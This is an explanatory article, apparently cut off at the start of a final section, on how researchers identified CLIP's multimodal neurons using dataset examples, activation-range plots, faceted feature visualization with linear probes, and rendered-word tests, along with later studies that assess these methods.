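# How CLIP's multimodal neurons were found: feature visualization, faceted visualization and probes

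## CLIP's neurons, the images that excite them, and the public catalogue

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. It learned from pictures on the internet and their captions, whereas most earlier image models had learned from fixed lists of categories. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that single neurons inside CLIP respond to a thing whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written name. They called these multimodal neurons and used several methods to work out what a neuron responds to. The simplest, which turned up the first multimodal neuron, is to run many images through the network and look at the ones that excite the neuron most.

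### Two networks and one layer

CLIP has an image network, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text network, which turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, compares every image with every caption, and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score high and the N² − N false ones score low. If $I_i$ and $T_j$ are the vectors of image i and caption j, scaled to length one, the score is $s_{ij} = e^{t}\, I_i \cdot T_j$, where t is a learned number. The quantity that training minimizes is

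$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term is small when image i matches its own caption better than any other caption in the batch, and the second is small when caption i matches its own image better than any other image. Training of this kind is called "contrastive". N was 32,768, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones. This is easier if it can recognize anything in a picture that a caption might mention, including who is in it, where it was taken and what is printed on it. Radford and colleagues noticed early in the project that CLIP was learning to read in a primitive way, although nobody had set it that task.

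Five of the eight CLIP models OpenAI trained process images with a ResNet, a standard type of convolutional network. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined but concentrated on the mid-sized RN50x4, which needs about four times the computation of the common ResNet-50.

A convolutional layer applies a set of filters at every position of a grid laid over the image. Each filter, or channel, produces a map of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position. Here and in most of this literature, a neuron is one channel, and its activation on an image is a single number that summarizes the map, such as its average or maximum. The network applies the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Researchers can also read the value before that step, and a strongly negative value shows what inhibits the neuron.

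The study looked at the last convolutional layer of the image network. In RN50x4 it has 2,560 channels by the specifications of Radford and colleagues, which agrees with the remark by Goh and colleagues that 64 neurons make up 2.5% of it. This layer holds the most abstract features the image network computes before it produces its output, and it also sits in a convenient place. A final "attention pooling" step takes weighted averages over the grid positions and converts the result into the image vector. As Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, point out, one can therefore write the image vector as a sum in which each term belongs to a single neuron:

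$$M(I) = \sum_{n}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^{h}(I)\; z_i^{n}(I)\; w^{n,h}.$$

Here $z_i^n$ is the value of neuron n at position i, $a_i^h$ is the weight that attention head h (one of several parallel averaging units) gives to that position, and $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector. No such sum exists for earlier layers, because a ReLU follows every addition between them and the last layer, which makes the computation nonlinear.

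The formula also implies that a neuron can have more than one effect, because it reaches the output through many heads, each with its own fixed vector. Bu and Gandelsman tested this on RN50x16, a larger CLIP model. When they replaced each neuron's contribution with a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes) fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they used a single direction for each combination of neuron and head, accuracy stayed at 70.7%. One neuron responded to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one head was largest for butterflies on clothing, so the images that excite a neuron only partly show what the network does with it.

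### The Spider-Man neuron and dataset examples

Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov, both at OpenAI, found the first multimodal neuron. Neuron 244 of RN50x4 responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character and spider-shaped icons, and to images of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, an older network. That neuron responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text. They also compared it with a human neuron that Quiroga and colleagues described in 2005, using recordings from electrodes in epilepsy patients. The human neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name.

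A neuron's facets are the distinct kinds of image that excite it. A neuron that detects grocery stores may have one facet for shop fronts and another for aisles. The Spider-Man neuron has photographic, drawn and written facets, all on one theme. A polysemantic neuron, by contrast, responds to several concepts with no evident connection. Goh and colleagues found one in CLIP that responds to actors and velociraptors, and another that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. As the second neuron suggests, the concepts in CLIP's polysemantic neurons often share something superficial, such as a string of letters, but the group could not rule out that these overlaps were coincidences.

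Not every concept has its own neuron. CLIP recognizes most public figures through combinations of neurons. OpenAI reported in its announcement that the team had looked for a "San Francisco" neuron and did not find one, even though CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in the city.

Petrov and Goh spotted neuron 244 among its dataset examples, the existing images that activate a neuron most strongly. To find such examples, a researcher runs a large collection of images through the network, records the activation of each neuron in the layer, and uses a program to keep the images that activate each neuron most. Someone then looks at those images, guesses what they have in common and writes a label. One pass over the collection covers all 2,560 neurons, so the slow part is looking at the images. Petrov built the system that did this at scale. For the neurons in the published overview,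 the team chose labels after viewing hundreds of images per neuron, along with synthesized images.

Dataset examples are real pictures, so a person can usually tell at a glance what they show. However, a collection without comics cannot reveal a response to comics. The top images may also share more than one property. If they all show a man in a red and blue suit in front of a city, a person cannot tell from the ranking alone whether the suit, the colours or the skyline excites the neuron.

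To estimate how many neurons people can interpret this way, Goh and colleagues sampled 50 from the last convolutional layer and sorted them by hand. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable, nine (18%) polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and three (6%) uninterpretable so far. They gave a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share, or about 1,640 to 2,250 of the layer's 2,560 neurons. The sample is large enough to support the claim that most neurons in the layer look interpretable, but too small to estimate the other shares precisely. For the uninterpretable share, an exact binomial interval runs from roughly 1% to 17%.

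The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors in judging the neurons, which are probably the larger worry. The researchers judged the neurons themselves, and the article gives neither a criterion for "interpretable" nor a second opinion. People are good at finding a common theme in a page of pictures, whether or not that theme is what activates the neuron.

In a stricter test, described in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked online workers to predict which of two new images activates a unit more. The workers were first shown nine images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it least. The researchers collected over 130,000 answers on 767 units in nine networks, including a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network. When the example images were natural, workers chose correctly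 about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well on CLIP's units as on those of the other models. But the two test images in that version were the most and least activating in ImageNet, and the researchers write that with less extreme images performance "breaks down dramatically". The units came from many layers, so the result does not contradict the 76% figure for the last layer. It does suggest that people who understand what activates a neuron most strongly may understand little about its weaker activations.

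### Below the top of the range

Goh and colleagues knew of the problem and examined a few neurons across their whole range of activation. They adapted a method that Cammarata and colleagues had used in 2020 on neurons that detect curves. The method divides the range between a neuron's most negative and most positive activations into buckets of equal width. A program then searches images from the same source as CLIP's training data, but not used in training, until each bucket holds the same number. Strong activations are rare, so filling the outer buckets can require searching millions of images. A labeller who cannot see the activations looks over the collected images, chooses a set of categories and assigns each image to one. The resulting plot shows what fraction of images falls in each category at each level of activation.

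Hiding the activations matters because a labeller who knew that a picture had scored high would be tempted to find the expected subject in it. The blinding is only partial, though, because the labeller chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron already in mind, and the plot cannot include a category that nobody thought of. Nick Cammarata, who made the plots, labelled more than 1,500 images for them.

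The best-known plot, made from about 650 images, concerns a neuron for Donald Trump, the one person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model. More than 90% of the images that activate it above 30 standard deviations relate to Trump. (Such a value would be extremely unlikely under a bell curve, but neuron activations have much thicker tails.) The plot also shows weaker and negative responses, which a page of top images would miss. People who worked with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activate the neuron less strongly, while rappers, video games, and symbols of black and gay rights produce negative activations. That last category held only four images, so the team also searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights", took the top ten results for each without looking at activations, and measured the neuron's response. The values were mostly three to six standard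 deviations below zero.

To plot the activations of one of the Africa neurons, the group labelled more than 400 images. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and similar national markers, while those of medium strength, which are far more common, mostly had to do with the ethnicity of the people shown. A flag is rare but nearly conclusive evidence of region, whereas almost any photograph of a person gives a weak hint. Anyone who labelled this neuron from its top images would have called it a detector of flags and place names and missed its response to ethnicity, which has the most obvious bearing on bias. The label also depends on what the labeller knows. The article calls this the East Africa neuron, yet the word that excites it most is "Ghana", a West African country, and the group said that it lacked the cultural knowledge to tell the model's three Africa neurons apart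 in any detail.

These plots measure precision, the share of images at a given activation that belong to a category. They do not measure recall, the share of a category's images that activate the neuron. The two are linked by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{activation}\mid\text{category}) = \frac{P(\text{category}\mid\text{activation})\;P(\text{activation})}{P(\text{category})},$$

and the plot supplies only the first factor on the right. Since every bucket holds the same number of pictures, the plot hides the fact that activations near zero are thousands of times more common than strong ones. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a million images include 100 of some politician. Twenty of them excite the neuron strongly, along with one unrelated picture, and the other 80 land near zero among 900,000 images of everything else. The top bucket is then 95% pure. In the bucket around zero the politician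 appears once in about 11,000 pictures, and a labeller who sees fifty of those will almost certainly see none. The plot looks close to perfect for a neuron that misses four fifths of its subject.

The team therefore also tested the Trump neuron on pictures chosen by who was in them. They searched the web for pictures of eleven public figures "giving a speech at a microphone", removed those without a clear view of the face, and plotted the neuron's median activation for each person. The results give some evidence about the neuron's recall, but only for clear, typical photographs of the kind an image search returns.

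In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much a neuron's weaker activations matter to the network. They set one neuron at a time to zero in a ResNet-50 and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Then they ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated what share of the total change came from the top-ranked images.

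| Images, ranked by activation | Share of effect, all layers | Share of effect, last stage of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

In the last stage, the closest counterpart to the layer that Goh and colleagues studied, each of a neuron's top 15 images counts for about ten times as much as an average image, but together the 15 account for only about a third of one percent of the neuron's behavior. One neuron in that stage responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based on its top images would leave out the animals.

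Oikarinen and Weng concluded that a description of a neuron should cover its whole range of activations, and proposed a weighted sum of up to ten concepts: predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(snow) + …. A separate image-text model estimates the probability that each concept is in the picture. For the last stage of ResNet-50, these sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier automatic labelling method. When the predicted values replaced the real ones inside the network, however, the score was only 0.07, on a scale where 1 is a perfect substitute and 0 is no better than using the neuron's average. They suspect that much of the shortfall comes from the neurons themselves, which may have no short description.

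This network was trained on ImageNet's classes, without captions, so the percentages can't be applied directly to CLIP. CLIP's last layer may well concentrate more of its effect in rare, strong activations. Still, the Africa neuron supports the same conclusion, and a label based on the top dozen images is not a reliable account of what a neuron does.

### What OpenAI released

Much of the evidence for a claim about a neuron is visual, so readers who can't look at the neuron have to trust the description. In April 2020, before CLIP existed, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with pictures for every neuron in the significant layers of eight or nine much-studied vision models (the launch post gives both numbers). Each neuron had its own web address, so a researcher who called one a car detector could link to it, and others could check the claim within seconds. Few outsiders could spare the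 hundreds of hours on a graphics processor that it can take to produce such pictures for a whole network.

With the 2021 article, OpenAI extended the catalogue to every neuron of RN50x4. For each neuron, it included dataset examples, images synthesized to excite the neuron, and the captions that a search had found to match it best. The company also released the weights of RN50x4 and RN101 so that anyone could run the networks. OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository loads a released model in a few lines, but its standard command returns the final image vector, so researchers have to read the neurons' activations from the last convolutional layer separately. OpenAI released less code for the study itself. Its *clip-featurevis* (2021) reproduces "some of the diagrams" in the article, is smaller than 8 kilobytes, and was last changed on 21 March 2021, seventeen days after publication.

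This was enough for outsiders to check a good deal. Anyone with a picture of a spider could measure neuron 244's response to it, and a sceptic of the 76% figure could draw another fifty neurons and judge them. Outsiders also applied the approach to other CLIP models. *DORA* (2022) used the settings from OpenAI's small repository on the CLIP model with a plain ResNet-50 and, after inspection of synthesized and top-activating images, listed groups of related neurons: three for money and finance, fourteen for the geography of Asia, and fourteen for reptiles. This supports the finding that CLIP models form neurons for regions and abstract themes. It does not test any particular neuron in RN50x4, because neuron numbers don't correspond across models. In March 2021 OpenAI was still undecided about releasing the larger RN50x16 and RN50x64, but both later became available, and Bu and Gandelsman worked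 with them.

The activation-level plots were harder to check. Goh and colleagues drew their images from a validation set with the same distribution as CLIP's training data, and OpenAI's list of released material does not include it. Radford and colleagues name one part of the training data that others could obtain, a filtered subset of the photo collection YFCC100M, but it made up only 3.7% of the whole. An outsider could build the same kind of plot from other pictures and see whether the images that strongly activated the Trump neuron still showed Trump. The percentages could differ even if the original work was flawless, because the fraction of images in a bucket that show a given subject depends on how common that subject is in the collection. A set of holiday photographs with few politicians would give a lower figure than images from the internet of 2019, where CLIP's data came from.

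## Synthesizing images for a neuron, one theme at a time

The photographs that most activate a neuron often share several properties, so they may not show which one excites it. Feature visualization instead starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Ideally, the result contains only what excites the neuron. But the method works poorly on neurons with several facets, and multimodal neurons have several by definition. For the CLIP study, Gabriel Goh therefore developed a version that draws one chosen kind of content at a time.

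### Climbing the gradient

Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on image x. In training, the images stay fixed and the network's weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The program computes how a small change in the colour of each pixel would affect the activation, and moves every pixel in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x},$$

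where η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat this 1,000 times per image. Zimmermann and colleagues used at least 2,500 steps, and a batch of images took them between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card.

This basic procedure tends to produce images that look like coloured static, because neural networks are sensitive to fine patterns that mean nothing to a person, and following the gradient produces those patterns. Researchers usually counter this by shifting, rescaling or rotating the image slightly at random before each step, which in effect maximizes the average activation over many such transformations. Static that depends on the exact alignment of pixels loses its effect when the image moves a little, but a face remains recognizable. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) also described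 the image by its frequencies instead of its pixels, which further reduces fine noise.

### A jumble, or one facet only

Each step makes the small change that raises the activation most. If a neuron responds both to shop fronts and to rows of fruit, some parts of the image may come to resemble one and some the other, leaving the whole incoherent. In other cases the image shows one facet clearly and none of the others. Goh and colleagues attribute the difference to mutual inhibition. When two facets suppress each other inside the network, drawing both would lower the activation, so the image shows only one.

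Starting again from different noise rarely helps. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, cite a 2009 experiment in which many random starts mostly led to the same final image. They started from averages of real images instead. For a neuron that represents one ImageNet class, they took the class's roughly 1,300 training images, recorded each image's 4,096 activations in a late layer, compressed these to two dimensions and sorted the points into ten clusters. They then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and ran gradient ascent from that average. For neurons in hidden layers, they clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most.

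With different starting images, the "grocery store" neuron produced separate pictures of produce, of a cashier and of the shop seen from the car park. Some were so specific that the network gave a higher probability to custard apples or figs than to a grocery store. The starting image makes a facet more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because nothing in the objective keeps the result close to the starting image.

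Olah and colleagues proposed synthesizing several images at once and adding a "diversity term", which favors sets of images that cause different activations in earlier layers. This method needs no dataset, but the weight of the diversity term must be tuned. Too much weight makes it harder to find images that strongly activate the neuron, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best weight could differ even between two units in the same layer.

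Neither method lets the researcher choose which facets appear. Someone who wants to know which facial expression excites a neuron for surprise can't make either method produce faces specifically.

### The faceted objective

Goh's method takes the theme as an input. The researcher collects images on the theme, such as faces, along with generic natural images, and runs both sets through the lower layers of the network. A linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, then learns to tell the two sets apart. Gradient ascent maximizes

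$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big).$$

- x is the image.
- g(x) is the list of activations that x causes in the chosen lower layer.
- f is the rest of the computation, from that layer up to the neuron, so f(g(x)) is the neuron's activation.
- ∇f(g(x)) is the gradient of f: how much the neuron's activation changes for a small increase in each lower activation.
- ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.
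- w is the list of the probe's weights, which are positive for activations typical of the theme, and wᵀ(…) multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results.

The first term alone is ordinary feature visualization. In the second, g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) estimates how much each lower activation currently contributes to the neuron, and the probe scores those contributions. Goh and colleagues report far worse pictures from a simpler objective, f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), in which the probe scores the activations themselves. They believe the gradient acts as a filter that plays down activations irrelevant to the neuron.

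An invented example with three lower channels and a linear f shows how the filter works.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, g | 2 | 1 | 5 | |
| Effect on the neuron, ∇f | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Probe weight, w | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | |
| Simpler bonus, w × g | 1 | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Gated bonus, w × g × ∇f | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The neuron's activation is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 7. The simpler bonus adds 10, all of it from channel 3, since channels 1 and 2 cancel out. Channel 3 has no effect on the neuron, yet gradient ascent would also strengthen it considerably, because one more unit of channel 3 raises the simpler objective by 2, compared with 3.5 for channel 1. The gated bonus is only 2, and channel 3 adds nothing to it however strong it becomes.

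When f is linear, with $a_i$ as the effect of channel i on the neuron, the whole objective reduces to

$$\sum_i (1 + w_i)\,a_i\,g_i.$$

The method therefore only multiplies each channel's existing contribution by 1 + wᵢ. In the example the factors are 1.5, 0 and 3, and the factor of 3 has no effect because channel 3 contributes nothing. A real network isn't linear, but the layers in between consist of linear operations and ReLUs, so the formula holds up to a constant as long as a small change to the image switches no ReLU on or off.

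The published formula also has a weakness when a probe weight falls below −1, because the factor turns negative and the ascent suppresses a channel that excites the neuron. The size of the weights matters a good deal, and the formula has no separate setting for the strength of the theme.

The group used SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, for the architecture, indoor and nature themes. For the pose theme, it used the bounding boxes in VOC2012, an object-recognition dataset. For the face theme, it combined Flickr-Faces-HQ with FairFace, a set of faces that its makers balanced by race, gender and age. The article gives no source for the text and logo themes. The choice of images matters because the probe learns whatever separates the two sets. If the face images were all close-up portraits of smiling people, the probe would respond to smiles and tight framing as well as faces.

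### What the themes brought out

OpenAI's announcement let readers switch between pictures of the same neuron under text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature themes, and an unsteered version. The face theme was especially useful for neurons that respond to emotions, producing smiles, crying faces or wide-eyed shock depending on the neuron. The theme and probe were the same for all these neurons, so the differences in expression must come from the neurons, apart from chance variation between runs.

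The mere presence of a face is much weaker evidence, since the researchers had asked for one. A strong enough probe could probably produce a face even for a neuron that faces hardly affect, because the gradient factor blocks only content that has no effect on the neuron. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a channel for eyes has an effect of 0.1 on some neuron but a probe weight of 30. Its weighted effect is 31 × 0.1 = 3.1, slightly more than that of a channel with an effect of 3 and no connection to faces.

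One could check for this by comparing the neuron's activation on the steered and unsteered pictures, or by applying the face theme to neurons unrelated to people. The article describes neither check, but readers can look for real faces among the neuron's dataset examples in Microscope.

Written words in a synthesized image are easier to verify. An early picture for the South African neuron contained the word "Imbewu". The researchers didn't know the word, so they can't have read it into the picture. They looked it up and learned that it was the name of a South African television drama.

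Synthesized images can also show whether a neuron responds to two separate things or to a feature they share. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cars and to the heads of cats. Feature visualization produced a complete cat's head, with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car, and Goh and colleagues concluded that the neuron responds to two unrelated things. Photographs alone could hardly have ruled out that it was detecting a shape common to headlights and eyes, because a photograph of a cat includes the whiskers whether or not the neuron responds to them.

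### How much people learn from them

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether synthesized images help people predict how a unit will respond. Online workers saw example images for a unit and guessed which of two photographs excites it more. The team compared synthesized examples with natural ones in seven of their nine models, including CLIP's ResNet-50, and workers did better with natural images in all seven. The other two models were vision transformers, one of them from the CLIP family, and the team knew of no generally accepted way to synthesize images for those. The analysis used the 76,000 answers that passed quality checks.

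When the researchers chose slightly less extreme test photographs for ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50, workers who had seen only synthesized images did little better than guessing. The design somewhat favours natural examples, because workers can match photographs by their general look. But a description of a neuron is mainly useful for predicting how it responds to real pictures, so the result counts against relying on synthesized images alone.

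A more basic doubt is whether a network processes synthesized images the same way as photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that process them differently. They added circuits of six units to the last layer of Inception-V1, each with a small classifier that told photographs from synthesized images 99.49% of the time. Such a circuit might pass on the signal of a feather unit when the input is a photograph, but that of a donut unit when the input is synthesized. Feature visualization then produces images of donuts for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs. Manipulating the whole layer this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

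Few developers would do this to their own models, but the team used the circuits as a guide to what to look for in an ordinary one. They took units in the last layer of an unaltered Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class. For each class, they compared the activations in every earlier layer when the network saw photographs and when it saw synthesized images. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthesized images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a synthesized "cat" image were no closer to those for cat photographs than the activations for pizza photographs were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Unnatural textures could explain a mismatch in the earliest layers, but the middle layers respond to parts of objects,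 which a faithful picture of a cat should contain.

Synthesized images can also produce much stronger responses than photographs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) used gradient ascent on a model that predicts brain activity from images. For a brain region that responds to faces, the resulting pictures contained face-like features but raised the predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face.

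Geirhos and colleagues also prove that someone who knows only which images activate a unit most and least, and that the unit belongs to a neural network, has no guarantee of predicting even whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always with other evidence such as dataset examples.

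Neither study tested the faceted method. Zimmermann and colleagues used ordinary feature visualization with a diversity term, and Geirhos and colleagues used the 2017 method. Faceted images might do better in the layer-by-layer comparison, since the probe favours contributions typical of real photographs. They would do little to answer the mathematical argument, because each still shows a neuron near the top of its range. Faceted images for the East Africa neuron could easily miss its response to ethnicity at medium activations.

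### Larger models and vision transformers

Goh and colleagues had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models and could not explain why. Similarly, Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, found some CLIP models particularly bad at producing images "without any obvious reason why".

Sensitivity to noise patterns may be part of the answer. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used gradient ascent to make images match a caption. Ordinary CLIP models mainly produced noise, while models trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool them produced recognizable content. Zimmermann and colleagues likewise found synthesized images more helpful for a robust ResNet-50 than for the standard one. Neither result shows that this is why the largest models of 2021 failed.

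Many newer image models are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same gradient ascent to one, ViT-B/16, and to three convolutional networks. The transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse, without clear outlines. *MACO*, a method from 2023, fixes the strength of each frequency at a value typical of natural images and adjusts only how the frequencies line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies MACO to the outputs and intermediate layers of vision transformers.

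*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports much clearer pictures. Its method starts from reference images that excite the neuron and adjusts the synthesized image until its activations have the same distribution as those of the reference images. For neurons inside the network, it first multiplies each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, so that grass behind a bird doesn't appear in a picture meant to show a beak. The gradient factor in Goh's objective serves the same purpose.

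*VITAL* tested pictures of ImageNet classes by having a separate CLIP model name the class. For the large transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP named the correct class for 68% of *VITAL*'s pictures, compared with 4% of *MACO*'s and 2% of those made with the 2017 method. A study with 58 people also favoured *VITAL*. However, the method copies statistics from real images of the class, which partly explains why its pictures are recognizable and makes them weaker evidence of what the neuron alone prefers. *VITAL* leaves CLIP's transformers to future work.

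With CLIP's transformers, researchers have mostly synthesized images to match a caption rather than to activate a neuron. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) adjust an image until its vector points in the same direction as the caption's. The image for "an interested person" had enlarged ears. A second CLIP model classified 98% of the images for "a successful student in university" as showing a man.

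Fort and Whitaker built the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels, which discourages fine noise. The pictures tended to spell out the caption in letters, a familiar problem, so they subtracted a fraction of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". The phrase steers the image away from the text facet, much as Goh's probe steers it towards a theme.

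Recent work often studies the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses an image generator to synthesize images for such features and judges them by eye, because researchers still have no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is.

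In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured whether synthetic images help predict a feature's activation. They took a real image, turned one feature up or down, and decoded the altered activations back into a picture. A language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then guessed which of two new photographs activated the feature more. The network represented the two photographs similarly, but the feature's activation differed strongly between them. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for SigLIP 2, an image-text model like CLIP.

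| Evidence shown | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 59.8 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| Most activating images | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.5 | 71.8 |
| Most activating and edited images | 63.8 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Most and least activating images | 67.9 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 69.2 | 71.1 | 71.0 | 73.9 |

Adding the edited images to the best set of natural ones raises accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Adding natural images that leave the feature inactive to the most activating ones helps more, raising accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. For DINOv3, an image model that learned without captions, the edited images also helped with birds and cars, but on ImageNet they lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%. These figures don't carry over directly to faceted visualization or to human viewers, because the images were edited from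 real photographs and a language model did the guessing. Still, they agree with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that natural images are the better guide and synthetic ones can add at most a little.

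## Testing neurons with words

Interpreting a neuron from a list of words takes less guesswork than interpreting it from photographs or synthesized images, where someone has to work out what the pictures have in common. Goh and colleagues used words in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both produce a list of words or phrases for each neuron.

| | Rendered words | Text feature visualization |
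|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | A picture of a word | A caption, as text |
| Network that processes it | Image network | Text network |
| What the score measures | How strongly the word excites the neuron | How much the neuron raises an image's match with the caption |
| Candidates | A fixed list of dictionary words | Any string |

Rendered words therefore test what goes into a neuron, while the caption search concerns its effect on CLIP's output.

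### Pictures of words

Chelsea Voss, a member of the team, studied the neurons' responses to dictionary words. A program draws each word as black text on a white background, runs the picture through the image network and records every neuron's activation. Sorting the words by activation produces a ranked list for each neuron. The pictures differ only in their letters, so differences in activation can't come from the background, as they might with photographs.

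The lists can also show whether a neuron responds to more than one word. A neuron for the colour yellow responds to "banana" and "lemon" as well as "yellow". Another responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", which have little in common except their meaning.

However, a neuron that responds to all writing also produces a ranked list of words, and the order may mean nothing. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) separated such neurons from the others in a CLIP ResNet. They made 495,000 pictures of colour names, varying the colours of the letters and background independently of the word. Some neurons responded to any word, some to one colour name in letters of any colour, and others to a colour whether it appeared as a word, in the letters or in the background. Only the last group is multimodal, and ranking black words on a white background could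 not have identified it.

### Counting region neurons

Goh and colleagues used the word lists to estimate how many neurons respond to a part of the world. They compiled a list of continents, countries, provinces and cities, along with the matching adjectives, currencies and names for inhabitants. For 64 neurons (2.5%) in RN50x4, all five top words were on this list. The share in other CLIP models was between 2% and 4%.

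This count misses neurons whose words only imply a region, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. The group therefore sorted the neurons by how many of their top five words were geographic and estimated the share of region neurons in each group. If $N_k$ neurons have k geographic words and a share $p_k$ of them are regional, the total is

$$N_{\text{region}} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} N_k\,p_k.$$

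About 4% of the layer, or roughly 100 neurons, counted as regional under a fairly conservative definition, and as much as 8%, or about 200, under a looser one. Much of the gap depends on whether the count includes polysemantic neurons with one regional meaning, or neurons such as one for entrepreneurship that also responds weakly to California on a map. The total is also sensitive to the share of regional neurons in the group with no geographic words. If that group held 2,000 neurons (an invented figure), a change of one percentage point in that share would add or remove 20.

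Unlabeled world maps can test region neurons without words, since many of these neurons respond to the part of the map that shows their region. But neurons for small areas, such as New York, may not respond to a world map at all.

### Word embeddings made from pictures

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, ideally with similar vectors for words with related meanings. Language researchers usually compute embeddings from text. Goh and colleagues instead computed each word's embedding from a picture of the word, by taking the image network's activations and subtracting the average activations over pictures of 10,000 English words.

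The subtraction matters because all the pictures show black text on white, and the neurons that respond to this make any two words look alike. Without it, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. With it, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52. (The group reported slightly different forms of the words for the two figures.)

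A simple model shows how little the first figure says. Write the activations for word w as $m + d_w$, where m is the average and $d_w$ is what distinguishes the word. If the $d_w$ are equally long and at right angles to m, then two words whose corrected similarity is c have an uncorrected similarity of

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2 + c\,\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert d\rVert^2}.$$

Treating the two reported pairs as one gives $\lVert m\rVert^2 \approx 23\,\lVert d\rVert^2$. Two unrelated words (c = 0) would then still score 23/24, about 0.96.

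The corrected similarity of 0.52 is more informative. No word was closer to "Terrorist" than "Muslims", apart from words containing "terror". The team had already found a neuron that responds to both "Terrorism" and "Islam", and took the embedding as evidence that the association isn't just an illusion created by looking at one neuron. They did not report the similarity without that neuron, so it's unclear how much of the 0.52 comes from it.

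### Spelling mixed with meaning

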